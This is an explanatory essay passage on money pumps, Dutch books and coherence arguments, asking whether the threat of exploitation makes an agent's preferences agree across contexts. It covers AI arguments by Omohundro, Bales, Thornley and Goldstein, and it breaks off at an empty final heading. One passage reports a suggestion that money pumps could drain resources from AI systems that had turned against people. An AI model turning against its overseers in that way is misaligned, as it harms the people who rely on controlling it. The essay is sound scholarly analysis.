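# Does the threat of exploitation force an agent's preferences to agree across contexts?

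## Money pumps, Dutch books and the argument from exploitability

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they should choose, between options whose results are often uncertain. An agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it is disposed to pick the first when both are available. Since the 1920s, philosophers and economists have argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences or beliefs exposes itself to a sure loss, because a trader who notices the inconsistency can offer a series of deals that the agent willingly accepts but that together are certain to lose it money. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used this reasoning to predict that very capable machines will act on a single consistent set of preferences, because they would lose too much otherwise.

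Many agents seem to get by without preferences that agree across contexts. A shopper may haggle over pennies at a market stall and tip generously an hour later. Whether the shopper loses anything by this depends on exactly how an inconsistency turns into a loss, which the classic cases show most clearly.

### A cycle and what it costs

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of this kind of reasoning, gives the standard example, set in a dean's office in 1955. A newly hired professor can have one of three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; or C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a $500 cut. But the professor prefers C to A, because the higher rank isn't worth a $1,000 cut. Although each preference is easy to understand, together they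 form a cycle, so whichever contract the professor has, there is another the professor prefers.

The professor starts with A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and a $20 bribe, and the professor pays. The dean then offers B for C and another $20, and finally A for B and another $20. The professor now holds the original contract and has lost $60, and the dean can start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less of something it values and no gain. A money pump doesn't need a fee on every trade. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a cycle through three pizza toppings in which two of the swaps are free, and the eater still ends with the same slice and a penny less.

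Gustafsson concedes that the professor could avoid the simple money pump by foreseeing it. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last. It would accept the final trade from B to A, so taking B at the second step means ending up with A minus the bribes. It prefers C to that, so it stops at C. Hiding the later offers from the agent would not make the argument work, because losing to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of a fault in your preferences.

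Gustafsson's repair is to put the fee first. Suppose the dean announces the whole scheme at the start. The professor, who holds A, can pay $20 now to keep A and receive no further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B for A, and if the professor refuses that too, the dean will offer C for A. The professor would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. The first offer is therefore in effect a choice between A minus $20 and B. The professor prefers A to B by more than $20 and so pays, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free. Because the professor pays despite knowing the whole scheme and reasoning correctly at each step, Gustafsson blames the cyclic preferences themselves.

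### Bets that lose either way

A similar trap exists for degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. In the usual argument, someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the same person also has a credence of 0.55 that it will stay dry. A bookmaker sells them the rain ticket for 60 cents and a matching ticket for dry weather for 55 cents. Exactly one ticket will pay out $1, so the buyer, who has spent $1.15, loses 15 cents whether or not it rains.

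A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose whatever happens. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who remarked in 1926 that "a cunning bettor" could make a book against a person with such beliefs. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the two theorems behind the remark. If an agent's betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss, and if the prices obey those laws, no such set exists. The argument needs both theorems, because if agents who obeyed the laws could also be exploited, the threat of exploitation would give nobody a reason to obey them.

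Both theorems are about bets that someone might place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the agent can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the opposite side of both tickets would give the agent a sure gain. The step from two acceptable bets to one unacceptable loss also relies on what Hájek calls the package principle, which says that the value of a set of bets to the agent is the sum of their separate values. This principle can fail, as in the encyclopedia's example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might happily take either of two $2 wagers but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home.

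An agent is exploitable, then, if the structure of its own preferences or beliefs leaves it open to a sure loss. Bales (2023) stresses in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that this sense is narrow. Fraudsters take money from people by giving them false information, employers by using their economic power, and investors by understanding the stock market better than the people they trade with. None of this requires cyclic preferences or incoherent credences, and having consistent preferences does not protect an agent against it.

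### From the axioms to the maximizer

The standard picture of a consistent agent is the expected-utility maximizer. Take a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected-utility theory applies the same sum to everything an agent cares about, putting utilities (numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome) in place of pounds and credences in place of the coin's known odds. For an act *a*, the formula is

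EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in that state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what the act would bring about in it. The maximizer picks the act with the highest total.

Few agents have an explicit table of utilities, but the formula can still describe an agent whose preferences between prospects satisfy four conditions, or axioms. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

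1. Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, provided A is likely enough, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C in which C is likely enough.
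4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to a gamble that gives B with that same probability, and C otherwise.

The professor violates the second axiom. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is some utility function for which the agent always chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility. This kind of result is called a representation theorem, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. The theorem guarantees that an observer could describe the agent's choices with one utility function, but not that the agent itself calculates anything.

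### The argument about capable agents

In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought this machinery into the discussion of future AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, held that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design taken from von Neumann's work on economics. Yudkowsky developed the idea in the following decade, and Bales later put it into premises so as to test them one at a time. In outline it runs:

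1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is exploitable.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not be exploitable.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will satisfy the axioms and, by the representation theorem, will act as expected-utility maximizers.

The case for the second premise rests on the effort developers put into making such systems competent. They keep the versions that do well and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes an agent less competent, this effort should tend to remove exploitability. Yudkowsky's own version is more guarded than the outline. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, limits the claim to violations simple enough for people to predict, and to cases where the optimizing process is strong and general enough to root out behaviour that is plainly worse than an alternative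 that takes few resources.

Even so, being exploitable does not by itself make an agent's preferences consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by Katja Grace, lists what must hold before the risk of loss leads an agent to change its own preferences. The agent must be able to detect the flaw, which may be a relation among preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The loss must be likely and large enough to be worth attention. The agent must respond by wanting to become consistent, though it might instead conclude that the money was well spent because each trade was a good one. It must also be able to alter its preferences. Grace infers that there is pressure toward consistency, but that it may often be too weak to matter. Bales goes further and rejects the premise in its absolute form, judging that an agent would probably lose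 more by making itself completely immune to exploitation than it would save.

### What the theorems leave out

The first premise has a different problem. Writers on AI safety often support it by appeal to "coherence theorems", which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes as results showing that an agent must look consistent in some particular way or else suffer some particular penalty. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose critique Bales cites, replies that no theorem of this form leads to expected-utility maximization. The representation theorem above, for example, involves no trades or losses. It shows only that an agent that breaks an axiom does not fit the formula. The Dutch book theorem does contain a penalty, but it constrains credences, not preferences, so the professor could have flawless credences and still go round the cycle.

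Thornley's distinction seems right, so a defender of the argument has to use a separate money pump for each axiom to show that breaking it leads to losing money. These money pumps rest on assumptions, which Gustafsson states openly. He assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance and that its preferences stay the same throughout the trades. He also assumes that when the agent prefers one thing to another, it will pay some small enough fee to get it, and that it chooses by considering only what it can still get, ignoring what it has already turned down.

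Gustafsson's money-pump arguments also build on one another. The argument for completeness doesn't assume the other axioms, but the one for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes all three. Without completeness, the other three arguments lack a premise they need. Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails, since an agent can leave some options unranked and avoid exploitation by following a simple rule about what it has previously refused. Bales suspects that the argument does work for the purpose of predicting behaviour.

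Continuity has no money pump. Gustafsson offers only an "almost" money pump, and Bales works through the case. Imagine an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but will never swap B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Such an agent will pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to escape a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller one. Each penny buys a lower risk of an outcome the agent dreads, so there is no guaranteed loss, even if the payments may look foolish. The first premise is therefore unsupported as a general claim about all four axioms. The gap is small for the question of consistency, because an agent that violates only continuity still has a complete and transitive ranking of everything and can apply that ranking in every context.

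It is also hard to say what counts as a violation. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. An observer can describe this agent as having been pumped, or as preferring bananas at noon, carrots at one and apples at two. On the second description, its preferences contain no cycle and it has lost nothing it cared about. With enough freedom in describing outcomes, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so Bales concludes that the prediction is empty until someone specifies which utility functions a capable agent is likely to have. Anyone who claims that an agent has been pumped therefore needs a rule for when outcomes count as different. Gustafsson's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference.

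A money pump also requires one agent to make every trade in the series and bear all the losses, as every case so far has assumed. In the dean's case, the three trades could instead be divided among three professors. The first holds A and prefers C, the second holds C and prefers B, and the third holds B and prefers A. Each pays $20, so the dean still collects $60, but nobody has been pumped, because each professor has bought a contract that he or she likes better than the old one. The preferences, taken together, still form a cycle, but no single person makes all three trades and loses $60. A lone professor whose preferences shifted with the setting, so that salary counted for more over the household accounts and rank for more among colleagues, would fall somewhere between the two cases. The dean would have to make each offer in the right setting, while the professor still held the contract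 from the previous trade.

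## What a context is and when preferences in two contexts conflict

A professor who cares more about salary when at home and more about rank when with colleagues has preferences that depend on context. A context is a kind of situation, such as a task, a market, a conversation or a role, in which an agent chooses according to the preferences active in it. Nearly everyone's choices vary with the situation, and most of this variation is harmless. Whether it is inconsistent depends on what varies.

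### Tea at home, coffee at work

Suppose someone drinks tea at home and coffee at work. This looks like a reversal only if the drinker cares about nothing except the drink. The drinker may instead have a single ranking of four options, from best to worst: coffee at work, tea at home, coffee at home and tea at work. That ranking is complete and transitive, and the drinker uses it everywhere. The setting is one of the things the drinker cares about, as the drink's temperature might be.

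Differences in exchange rates cause more trouble. An exchange rate is how much of one good an agent will give up for a unit of another. Suppose someone pays £30 on Tuesday for a delivery that saves an hour's trip, then makes an hour's trip on Saturday to save a £10 delivery charge. Making the trip on Tuesday and paying for delivery on Saturday would also have taken an hour, and would have cost £20 less. If the person doesn't mind which day the free hour falls on, their choices are dominated, meaning that another available combination was better in some respect they care about and worse in none. But if weekdays are exhausting and a free hour on Tuesday is worth more to them, the two hours are different goods, and the person is no more inconsistent than the tea drinker.

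An agent's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, can also differ between settings. For example, someone might sit on a town's conservation committee that wants to save a meadow, and also work for a builder who wants to put houses on it. Having two goals isn't inconsistent in itself, even when they compete for the same evenings, but it becomes a problem when work for one goal undoes work for the other. If this person spends £100 on leaflets for the meadow and £100 on leaflets for the houses, and the campaigns cancel out, they could have kept the £200 without setting back either goal.

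The same test applies to all these people. Their preferences in two contexts conflict if some available combination of results dominates the combination they get from their choices in both contexts, when the results are described in terms of everything they care about. The test requires no trader, although a difference in exchange rates would also let a trader profit by arbitrage, buying at one rate and selling at the other. Philosophers disagree about what a description of everything an agent cares about may include.

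### The last apple

Choices can look inconsistent until one knows the reason for them. In a well-known example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. Standard theories of choice rule out this combination, because an option good enough to choose from a larger set should still be good enough to choose from a smaller set that contains it. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing her objectives, values or norms. Both of the guest's choices follow from her liking apples and having a rule against taking the last one.

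Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss another of Sen's cases, in which the setting changes what a person believes. Someone would rather have tea at a distant acquaintance's house than stay at home. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the same person stays at home, having learned from the offer that people take cocaine there. Tea in such a house is a different prospect from tea in an ordinary one, and the person can rank both against staying at home without changing that ranking.

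Bossert and Suzumura handle the apple case by building the norm into the test of consistency. They list each option the norm forbids and the menu from which it is forbidden. A person passes if some single ranking places each choice at least as high as every permitted alternative. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple from a basket that holds only one, and a ranking with apples above nothing fits everything she does. A guest with the same norm who took one of two apples but nothing from a basket of three would still fail, because no ranking fits both choices. However, Bossert and Suzumura put no limit on what a norm may forbid, so everybody passes if the list can include every option a person happens not to choose.

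### How finely to describe an outcome

The same difficulty arises when one defends an agent against a charge of inconsistency by making the setting part of the outcome. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. With three outcomes, these preferences form a cycle. The cycle disappears if staying at home like a coward counts as a fourth outcome, because Maurice then ranks merely staying at home first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home like a coward.

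Maurice's reasons make sense, but the same redescription can remove anyone's cycle. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has peculiar feelings about particular pairings. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences no longer form a cycle. If every such split is legitimate, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

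Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, treats this as a problem for moderate followers of David Hume. They hold that no preference is irrational on its own but that some patterns of preference are, and unlimited redescription leaves them with no patterns to object to. Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's rule, given earlier, is the same in substance. Cowardice may count as such a difference, since it plausibly makes an evening at home worse, but the mere presence of Volkswagen on the menu does not.

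This answer requires someone to judge which preferences are reasonable, which consistency was supposed to make unnecessary. Filipović gives an example where that judgement is difficult. Suppose Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is hard to say whether feeling silly makes staying home a different outcome without first deciding whether his preference is rational, which is what the rule was meant to settle.

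The philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid judging Maurice's values by asking him about choices he could never face. Maurice imagines staying at home as it would be if Rome were the alternative, and compares that with mountaineering. If he prefers staying at home when it wouldn't be cowardly, his preferences are rational. If he doesn't, or had never noticed the cycle, they are irrational. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason. She would feel homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she may well fail the comparison that clears him. Filipović adds that Herb could easily have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier requires. Dreier's questions can therefore expose an oversight,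 but they can't rule out a strange preference that someone sincerely holds.

Mamou answers that the description should include, from the start, whatever is relevant to the agent, and that decision theory does not determine whether the description is legitimate. Filipović points out that Herb meets this standard because the pairing matters to him.

Maurice can still lose money even though he ranks his four outcomes consistently. Suppose he holds a mountaineering ticket. He pays a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, then a little more to stay at home. The trader now offers him mountaineering again, and he pays for it to avoid being a coward. He has his original ticket back and less money. Broome thinks we can't conclude anything about Maurice's rationality from this. By making the last offer, the trader took away the innocent evening at home that Maurice had just bought, which is like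 stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader used no special knowledge, and that according to money-pump arguments, consistency should protect agents from exactly this sort of trade.

They are measuring different losses. If we count only tickets and money, Maurice has paid for nothing. By his own standards, he paid to escape an embarrassment that the last offer created. If he had seen that offer coming, he would have stopped at Rome, knowing that his evening at home would not stay innocent. Including the setting in the description of an outcome can therefore make an agent's preferences consistent without protecting its money from a trader who deals only in tickets. Filipović would rather describe outcomes as things that people can trade and accept that transitivity is not required in every domain.

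### When any behaviour counts as consistent

The earlier objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function also relies on unlimited redescription. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) raised it in the debate about AI, and Bales constructs such a function by assigning positive utility to each thing the agent does and zero to everything else it could have done. By this standard, a machine that twitches at random is a maximizer, and so is an agent that reverses all its preferences whenever it enters a new room.

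Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, traces the difficulty to an ambiguity about what preferences are about. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about where to be at each moment, they form a cycle. If they are about whole histories, the traveller may simply like going round in circles. Allowing only preferences about momentary states would exclude ordinary goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read a certain book in every year of the next thousand, and the state of the world at a single moment doesn't show whether that has happened. But if preferences can be about whole histories, any observed sequence of actions is consistent with some set of preferences.

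This would make the question about contexts trivial. An agent with entirely separate preferences at home and at work would already be maximizing one utility function, because each outcome would include the setting, and the threat of exploitation would change nothing. To be interesting, the claim must be that an agent will come to rank or price *the same thing* alike in different contexts, which requires a criterion for what counts as the same thing.

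Defenders of the argument repair it by appealing to resources. An agent often wants money, energy and time only for what they can bring about. If the traveller values both money and the journeys only in this way, then the traveller has spent $150 to be in the same place, and nobody can explain the loss away by supposing that the traveller wanted to spend the money for its own sake. More generally, an agent that uses up more of a resource and gets no more of anything it values has done worse under every utility function that treats the resource purely as a means. Claims of this kind can turn out to be false. Even a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and biologists could discover that it wastes some.

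Shah accepts that the argument is substantive once someone has specified the resources, and objects only to drawing conclusions from a system's intelligence alone. A related reply treats histories as equivalent if no developer or training process would distinguish between them. This excludes a utility function that rewards only one exact sequence of random twitches, because nobody selects machines for that sequence. However, the reply relies on what developers or training processes select for, which may differ from what the agent cares about. Bales suggests looking for limits on an AI's likely utility function in existing systems, or in a general tendency toward simple goals. The drawback is that the prediction no longer follows from a few axioms and depends on substantial knowledge of the system.

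The reply from resources applies across contexts only where the contexts share a resource. A household spends the same money at the market and at the garage, so its losses from bad bargains in both places add up. But favours owed among colleagues may be worthless at home, so an agent could waste favours at work and goodwill at home without the two mistakes depleting any shared stock.

### Whose preferences conflict

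So far the agent in both contexts has been the same individual, but some agents have parts that choose separately. Bales describes a company board with three members who vote on pairs of options. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking can be transitive even though the board's majority decisions form a cycle. The preferences of successive governments can also form a cycle, if the first prefers X to Y, the second Y to Z and the third Z to X.

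The three professors described earlier each paid the dean with their own money and were satisfied, whereas the board pays from the company's account. If a trader led the board around the cycle, the company's owners would lose money and gain nothing, even if each vote gave the majority what it wanted. The owners of a common fund can therefore lose money this way even though no individual has inconsistent preferences.

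### One model, many conversations

A large language model (LLM) assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text, and the system running it either picks the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model normally starts each new conversation without the text of earlier ones. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the choices a model makes in separate conversations are bound to be cyclic.

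The argument assumes that the model's probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they depend on what the words mean. For instance, the model must be as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a claim is true as it is to answer "no" when asked whether the claim is false. The argument also assumes that the model is uncertain, so that it spreads its probability over several possible rankings of the options. Goldstein then supposes that the system always gives the most probable answer and that its probabilities are as follows.

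| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Most probable answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

When asked about each pair in a fresh conversation, the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If it would also pay a small amount for each swap, a trader can use it as a money pump by leading it around this cycle repeatedly. The cycle arises in the same way as on Alice's board, with a weighted vote over four rankings.

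Goldstein constructs a Dutch book in the same way. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the view that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely. It gives 0.3 to each of two other views, on which the chances are 10% and 20%, or 20% and 10%. If the model picks the most probable answer to each question, it puts A at 30% and B at 40%, but "A or B" at only 30%, because both of the other views give that figure and their combined probability is 0.6. Betting at these prices on tickets that pay $100, the model buys the A ticket for $30 and the B ticket for $40, sells an "A or B" ticket for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could avoid this by averaging the three views instead, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B".

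Cycles need not occur. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, 0.3 to A, C, B and 0.3 to B, A, C. The model is semantically coherent and uncertain, yet its most probable answers put A over B, B over C and A over C, which is not a cycle. Goldstein says that for cycles to occur the model must spread its probability over enough rankings, and grants that much depends on whether those rankings largely agree. A model that draws its answers at random is easier to exploit, since it may pay to swap B for C and then, when asked about the same pair again, pay to swap back.

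The assumptions are also open to question. Goldstein defends them by arguing that training rewards accurate prediction of human text, which is varied but mostly logical, and penalizes extreme probabilities. A model could avoid cycles by treating some questions as secondary and basing its answer about A and C on its answers about the other pairs, but it would then predict text less accurately. This defence is weaker for the chatbots people use. As Goldstein notes, developers train them further toward answers that users prefer, and that training could make a model nearly certain of its choices. We would need to measure how often real models choose in cycles, because the argument can't settle it.

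The problem can disappear within one conversation because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. After stating that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, a sufficiently capable model can infer that "A or B" must be 70% likely. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. The agent of the model would be a single agent with the same beliefs and desires in every conversation. The agent of the context exists only within one conversation. The early answers can settle what it wants, so another conversation with the same model may produce an agent with different preferences.

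Suppose a trader sells the model A in exchange for B in one conversation, B for C in another and C for A in a third. Whether anyone has lost depends on what carries over between the conversations. In Goldstein's betting game, the prompt gives the model a budget of $1,000. If every conversation starts with a new budget and nothing carries over, each agent of the context has paid for something it preferred, like each of the three professors. To call the result a loss to the agent of the model, we would have to show that such an agent exists and cares about the total. The cyclic answers are evidence against its having stable preferences.

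The result is different if a firm uses the model to manage its stock and all the conversations draw on the firm's account. After the three trades, the firm has the same goods but has paid three fees. It has lost money even if there is no agent of the model and each agent of the context cares only about its own conversation. The firm has a reason to prevent further losses, for example by giving each new conversation a record of the previous trades. If the agents of the context also care about the firm's balance, they have lost something too, and each would have a reason to consult such a record.

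Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from AI systems that had turned against them. This would work only on systems that share resources across conversations. It might also fail if the system can read a record of its earlier trades, because it can then refuse to repeat the cycle.

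## When two contexts can be traded against each other

Suppose an agent values an hour of computing at 3 credits when it is at work and at 5 credits when it is at home. The hour is on the same machine and does the same job either way, and the agent doesn't care for its own sake where it is when it trades. At work it owns one such hour. A trader offers 3 + *e* credits for it, where *e* is a small amount, and the agent sells because the offer is above its rate at work. In the evening the trader offers to sell the hour back for 5 − *e*, and the agent buys because this is below its rate at home. The agent has the same hour as before and has lost

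(5 − *e*) − (3 + *e*) = 2 − 2*e* credits.

If *e* is 0.10, the agent received 3.10, paid 4.90 and lost 1.80. By its own rates it still gained 0.10 on each deal, because it valued the hour at 3 when giving it up and at 5 when getting it back.

This is arbitrage, with one agent setting both prices. The example assumes that the agent would buy and sell at the same price within each context, as the simplest Dutch book arguments do. Many agents would charge more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If this agent's lowest selling price at work were 3.80 and its highest buying price at home were 4.20, the trader could make at most 0.40. A trader can profit only if the agent's lowest selling price in one context is below its highest buying price in the other.

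A trader can plan on taking these 1.80 credits repeatedly if the following conditions hold. The agent can still lose credits when some of them fail.

1. The hour can move between the two contexts, and so can the credits.
2. Someone can trade with the agent in both.
3. That party knows roughly what the agent will accept in each.
4. The gap between the rates is greater than the cost of trading.
5. The agent doesn't notice the pattern and stop.
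6. One agent bears the total.

### What the trader needs

Suppose the agent can only use the hour from its office. A trader who buys it for 3.10 can't deliver it in the evening, and can only sell it back at work for a little under 3. The trader loses money, and the agent can keep both rates indefinitely. Exploiting the agent also requires credits that carry over between the two contexts. If the trader bought the hour at work with canteen vouchers and sold it back in the evening for credits, the agent would end the day with its hour, some vouchers and fewer credits. Whether it had lost would depend on what it could do with the vouchers.

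Two traders who deal with each other can exploit the agent even if no trader can reach both places. One buys the hour from the agent at work for 3.10 and sells it for 4 to the other, who sells it to the agent at home for 4.90. The agent still loses 1.80, which the traders share. The agent could lose just as much to two people who don't know each other, if a colleague happened to want an hour during the day and a neighbour happened to have one for sale that night. But nobody would have a reason to make both offers, so the loss would depend on luck.

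A trader who mixes up the two rates, buying at home for 5.10 and selling at work for 2.90, gives the agent 2.20 credits. But a trader can profit without knowing the exact rates. Buying at work for 3.50 and selling at home for 4.50 also works, as does any pair of prices between 3 and 5 that are far enough apart to cover the costs. Knowing the rates makes a sure loss much more likely, but Hájek points out that a fool or a kindly benefactor could also inflict one by accident.

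The trader's knowledge must also be limited, because losing to someone with better information doesn't count as exploitation in the strict sense. The trader must know the agent's rates to plan the deals, so Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, infers that the agent must know them too. An agent with compartmentalized preferences may not. At work, it might have no idea what it would pay for an hour at home. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, reports a similar argument from the philosopher David Christensen, that a bookmaker who knows more about the agent's credences than the agent does has an informational advantage like any other. By that standard, an agent that can't see its own rates loses 1.80 through ignorance. This matters for deciding whether its preferences are at fault, but the loss is the same either way.

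Trading costs protect the agent. If it costs the trader 2.50 credits to move and resell an hour, no pair of prices will satisfy both the agent and the trader. If it costs 0.50, the trader can profit whenever the gap between the agent's rates is greater than 0.50, but not otherwise. The threat of exploitation therefore gives the agent a reason to bring its rates within 0.50 of each other, but no reason to make them equal.

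### Seeing it coming

An agent that checks its balance after the first day can refuse to deal with the trader again. This limits its loss to 1.80, although another trader might take the same amount from it. The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that the agent needn't lose even once. Rabinowicz quotes him in *Money Pump with Foresight* as saying that a person who sees "which way the wind is blowing" may well turn down the offer.

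Whether this works depends on what the trader does after a refusal. If the trader has no other hours to sell, refusing at work ends the trading. The agent can foresee that it will end up with one hour either way, but with 1.80 fewer credits if it sells, so it refuses.

But the trader may have other hours and offer one at home in any case. Rabinowicz calls such an exploiter persistent, and shows that persistence defeats foresight in agents with cyclic preferences. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already used the same idea for bets. It works on two exchange rates as well. The agent has four possible results:

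| | Buys at home | Refuses at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sells at work | 1 hour, 1.80 credits down | No hours, 3.10 credits up |
| Refuses at work | 2 hours, 4.90 credits down | 1 hour, no change |

At work, the agent values an hour at 3 credits and can sell one for 3.10 whatever it does later, so it sells. At home, it values an hour at 5 credits and can buy one for 4.90 whatever it did earlier, so it buys. It ends up in the top left cell, although the bottom right cell is better at either rate. The agent's two contexts are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by its own standard if it trades, whatever the other does, but both would have done better if neither had traded. This assumes that a second hour is worth as much as the first, and that selling at work doesn't make the agent less willing to buy at home.

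Thinking ahead helps more when the parts of an agent want the same thing and differ only in what they know. *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) describes three people who share a fund from which any of them can bet. In the dark, each puts on a hat that is black or white depending on the toss of a fair coin. The chance that the three hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so any of the players would pay $3 for a ticket that pays $4 in that case. When the lights come on, each player can see the other two hats, and at least one must see two of the same colour. For that player the chance has fallen to 1/2, so $2 now seems a fair price for selling such a ticket. A bookmaker who sells at $3 and buys at $2 seems sure to make $1.

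Rabinowicz at first thought such a case would yield a paradox, but he and Bovens concluded that the scheme fails once the players think strategically. Suppose a player sees two matching hats. If her own hat matches too, the other players also see matching hats. The bookmaker wants only one ticket, so if the others are willing to sell, the group doesn't need her to. If her hat is different, she is the only one willing to sell, and the group will receive $2 and pay out $4. Since she cares about the shared fund, she shouldn't sell. The agent with two exchange rates can't escape this way, because it values an hour differently at work and at home, and reasoning about the facts won't remove that difference.

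### One account or two

So far the agent has had one stock of hours and one balance of credits. Suppose instead that it keeps separate accounts of hours and credits for work and for home, and that in each context it cares only about that context's account. The trader makes the same two offers. At work the agent sells an hour it values at 3 credits for 3.10, and at home it buys an hour it values at 5 credits for 4.90. Each account gains 0.10 credits, as the agent values hours in that context.

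Nobody has lost anything. The hour has moved from an account where it was worth 3 credits to one where it is worth 5, which creates a surplus of 2. The trader keeps 1.80 of that, in effect as a fee for bringing the two accounts together. Merchants do the same when they buy from one person and sell to another with different tastes. The two accounts could have done better by trading directly at a price of 4, which would have given each a gain of 1.

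The same deals produce a loss if two parties pool what they own but still decide separately. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a husband and wife who disagree about how likely something is. A bookmaker sells a bet on it to the more confident spouse, buys the same bet from the other for less, and makes a sure profit. Miller observes that if the couple's finances are joint, this profit is a sure loss for both of them. Following Christensen, he treats such a couple as structurally equivalent to one person whose opinion changes over time, since we can turn either case into the other by exchanging a second person and a later self.

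Which goods the parties share also matters. Suppose the work and home accounts pool their credits but not their hours. After the trader's visit, the shared balance is down by 1.80 credits and an hour has moved from work to home. At home the agent considers this a bargain, because it has gained an hour worth 5 credits. At work it considers itself worse off, because it has lost both an hour and credits. The agent could have moved the hour for free, so the credits paid to the trader were wasted, but only at work does it judge the result worse than the starting point.

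In Bovens and Rabinowicz's terms, the exposed group has common assets and decentralized powers. It can remove the danger by dividing the assets or deciding together. Miller suggests a further remedy through a comparison with computer systems in which two processors output different values for the same input. With only two processors there is no majority to follow, so the system needs a check that both accept. An agent with a single balance could use such a check to compare its rates at work and at home before approving a trade. Someone with separate budgets for the office and the household may never need one, unless the two budgets draw on the same money or the person cares about the total.

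### When repeated trade closes the gap

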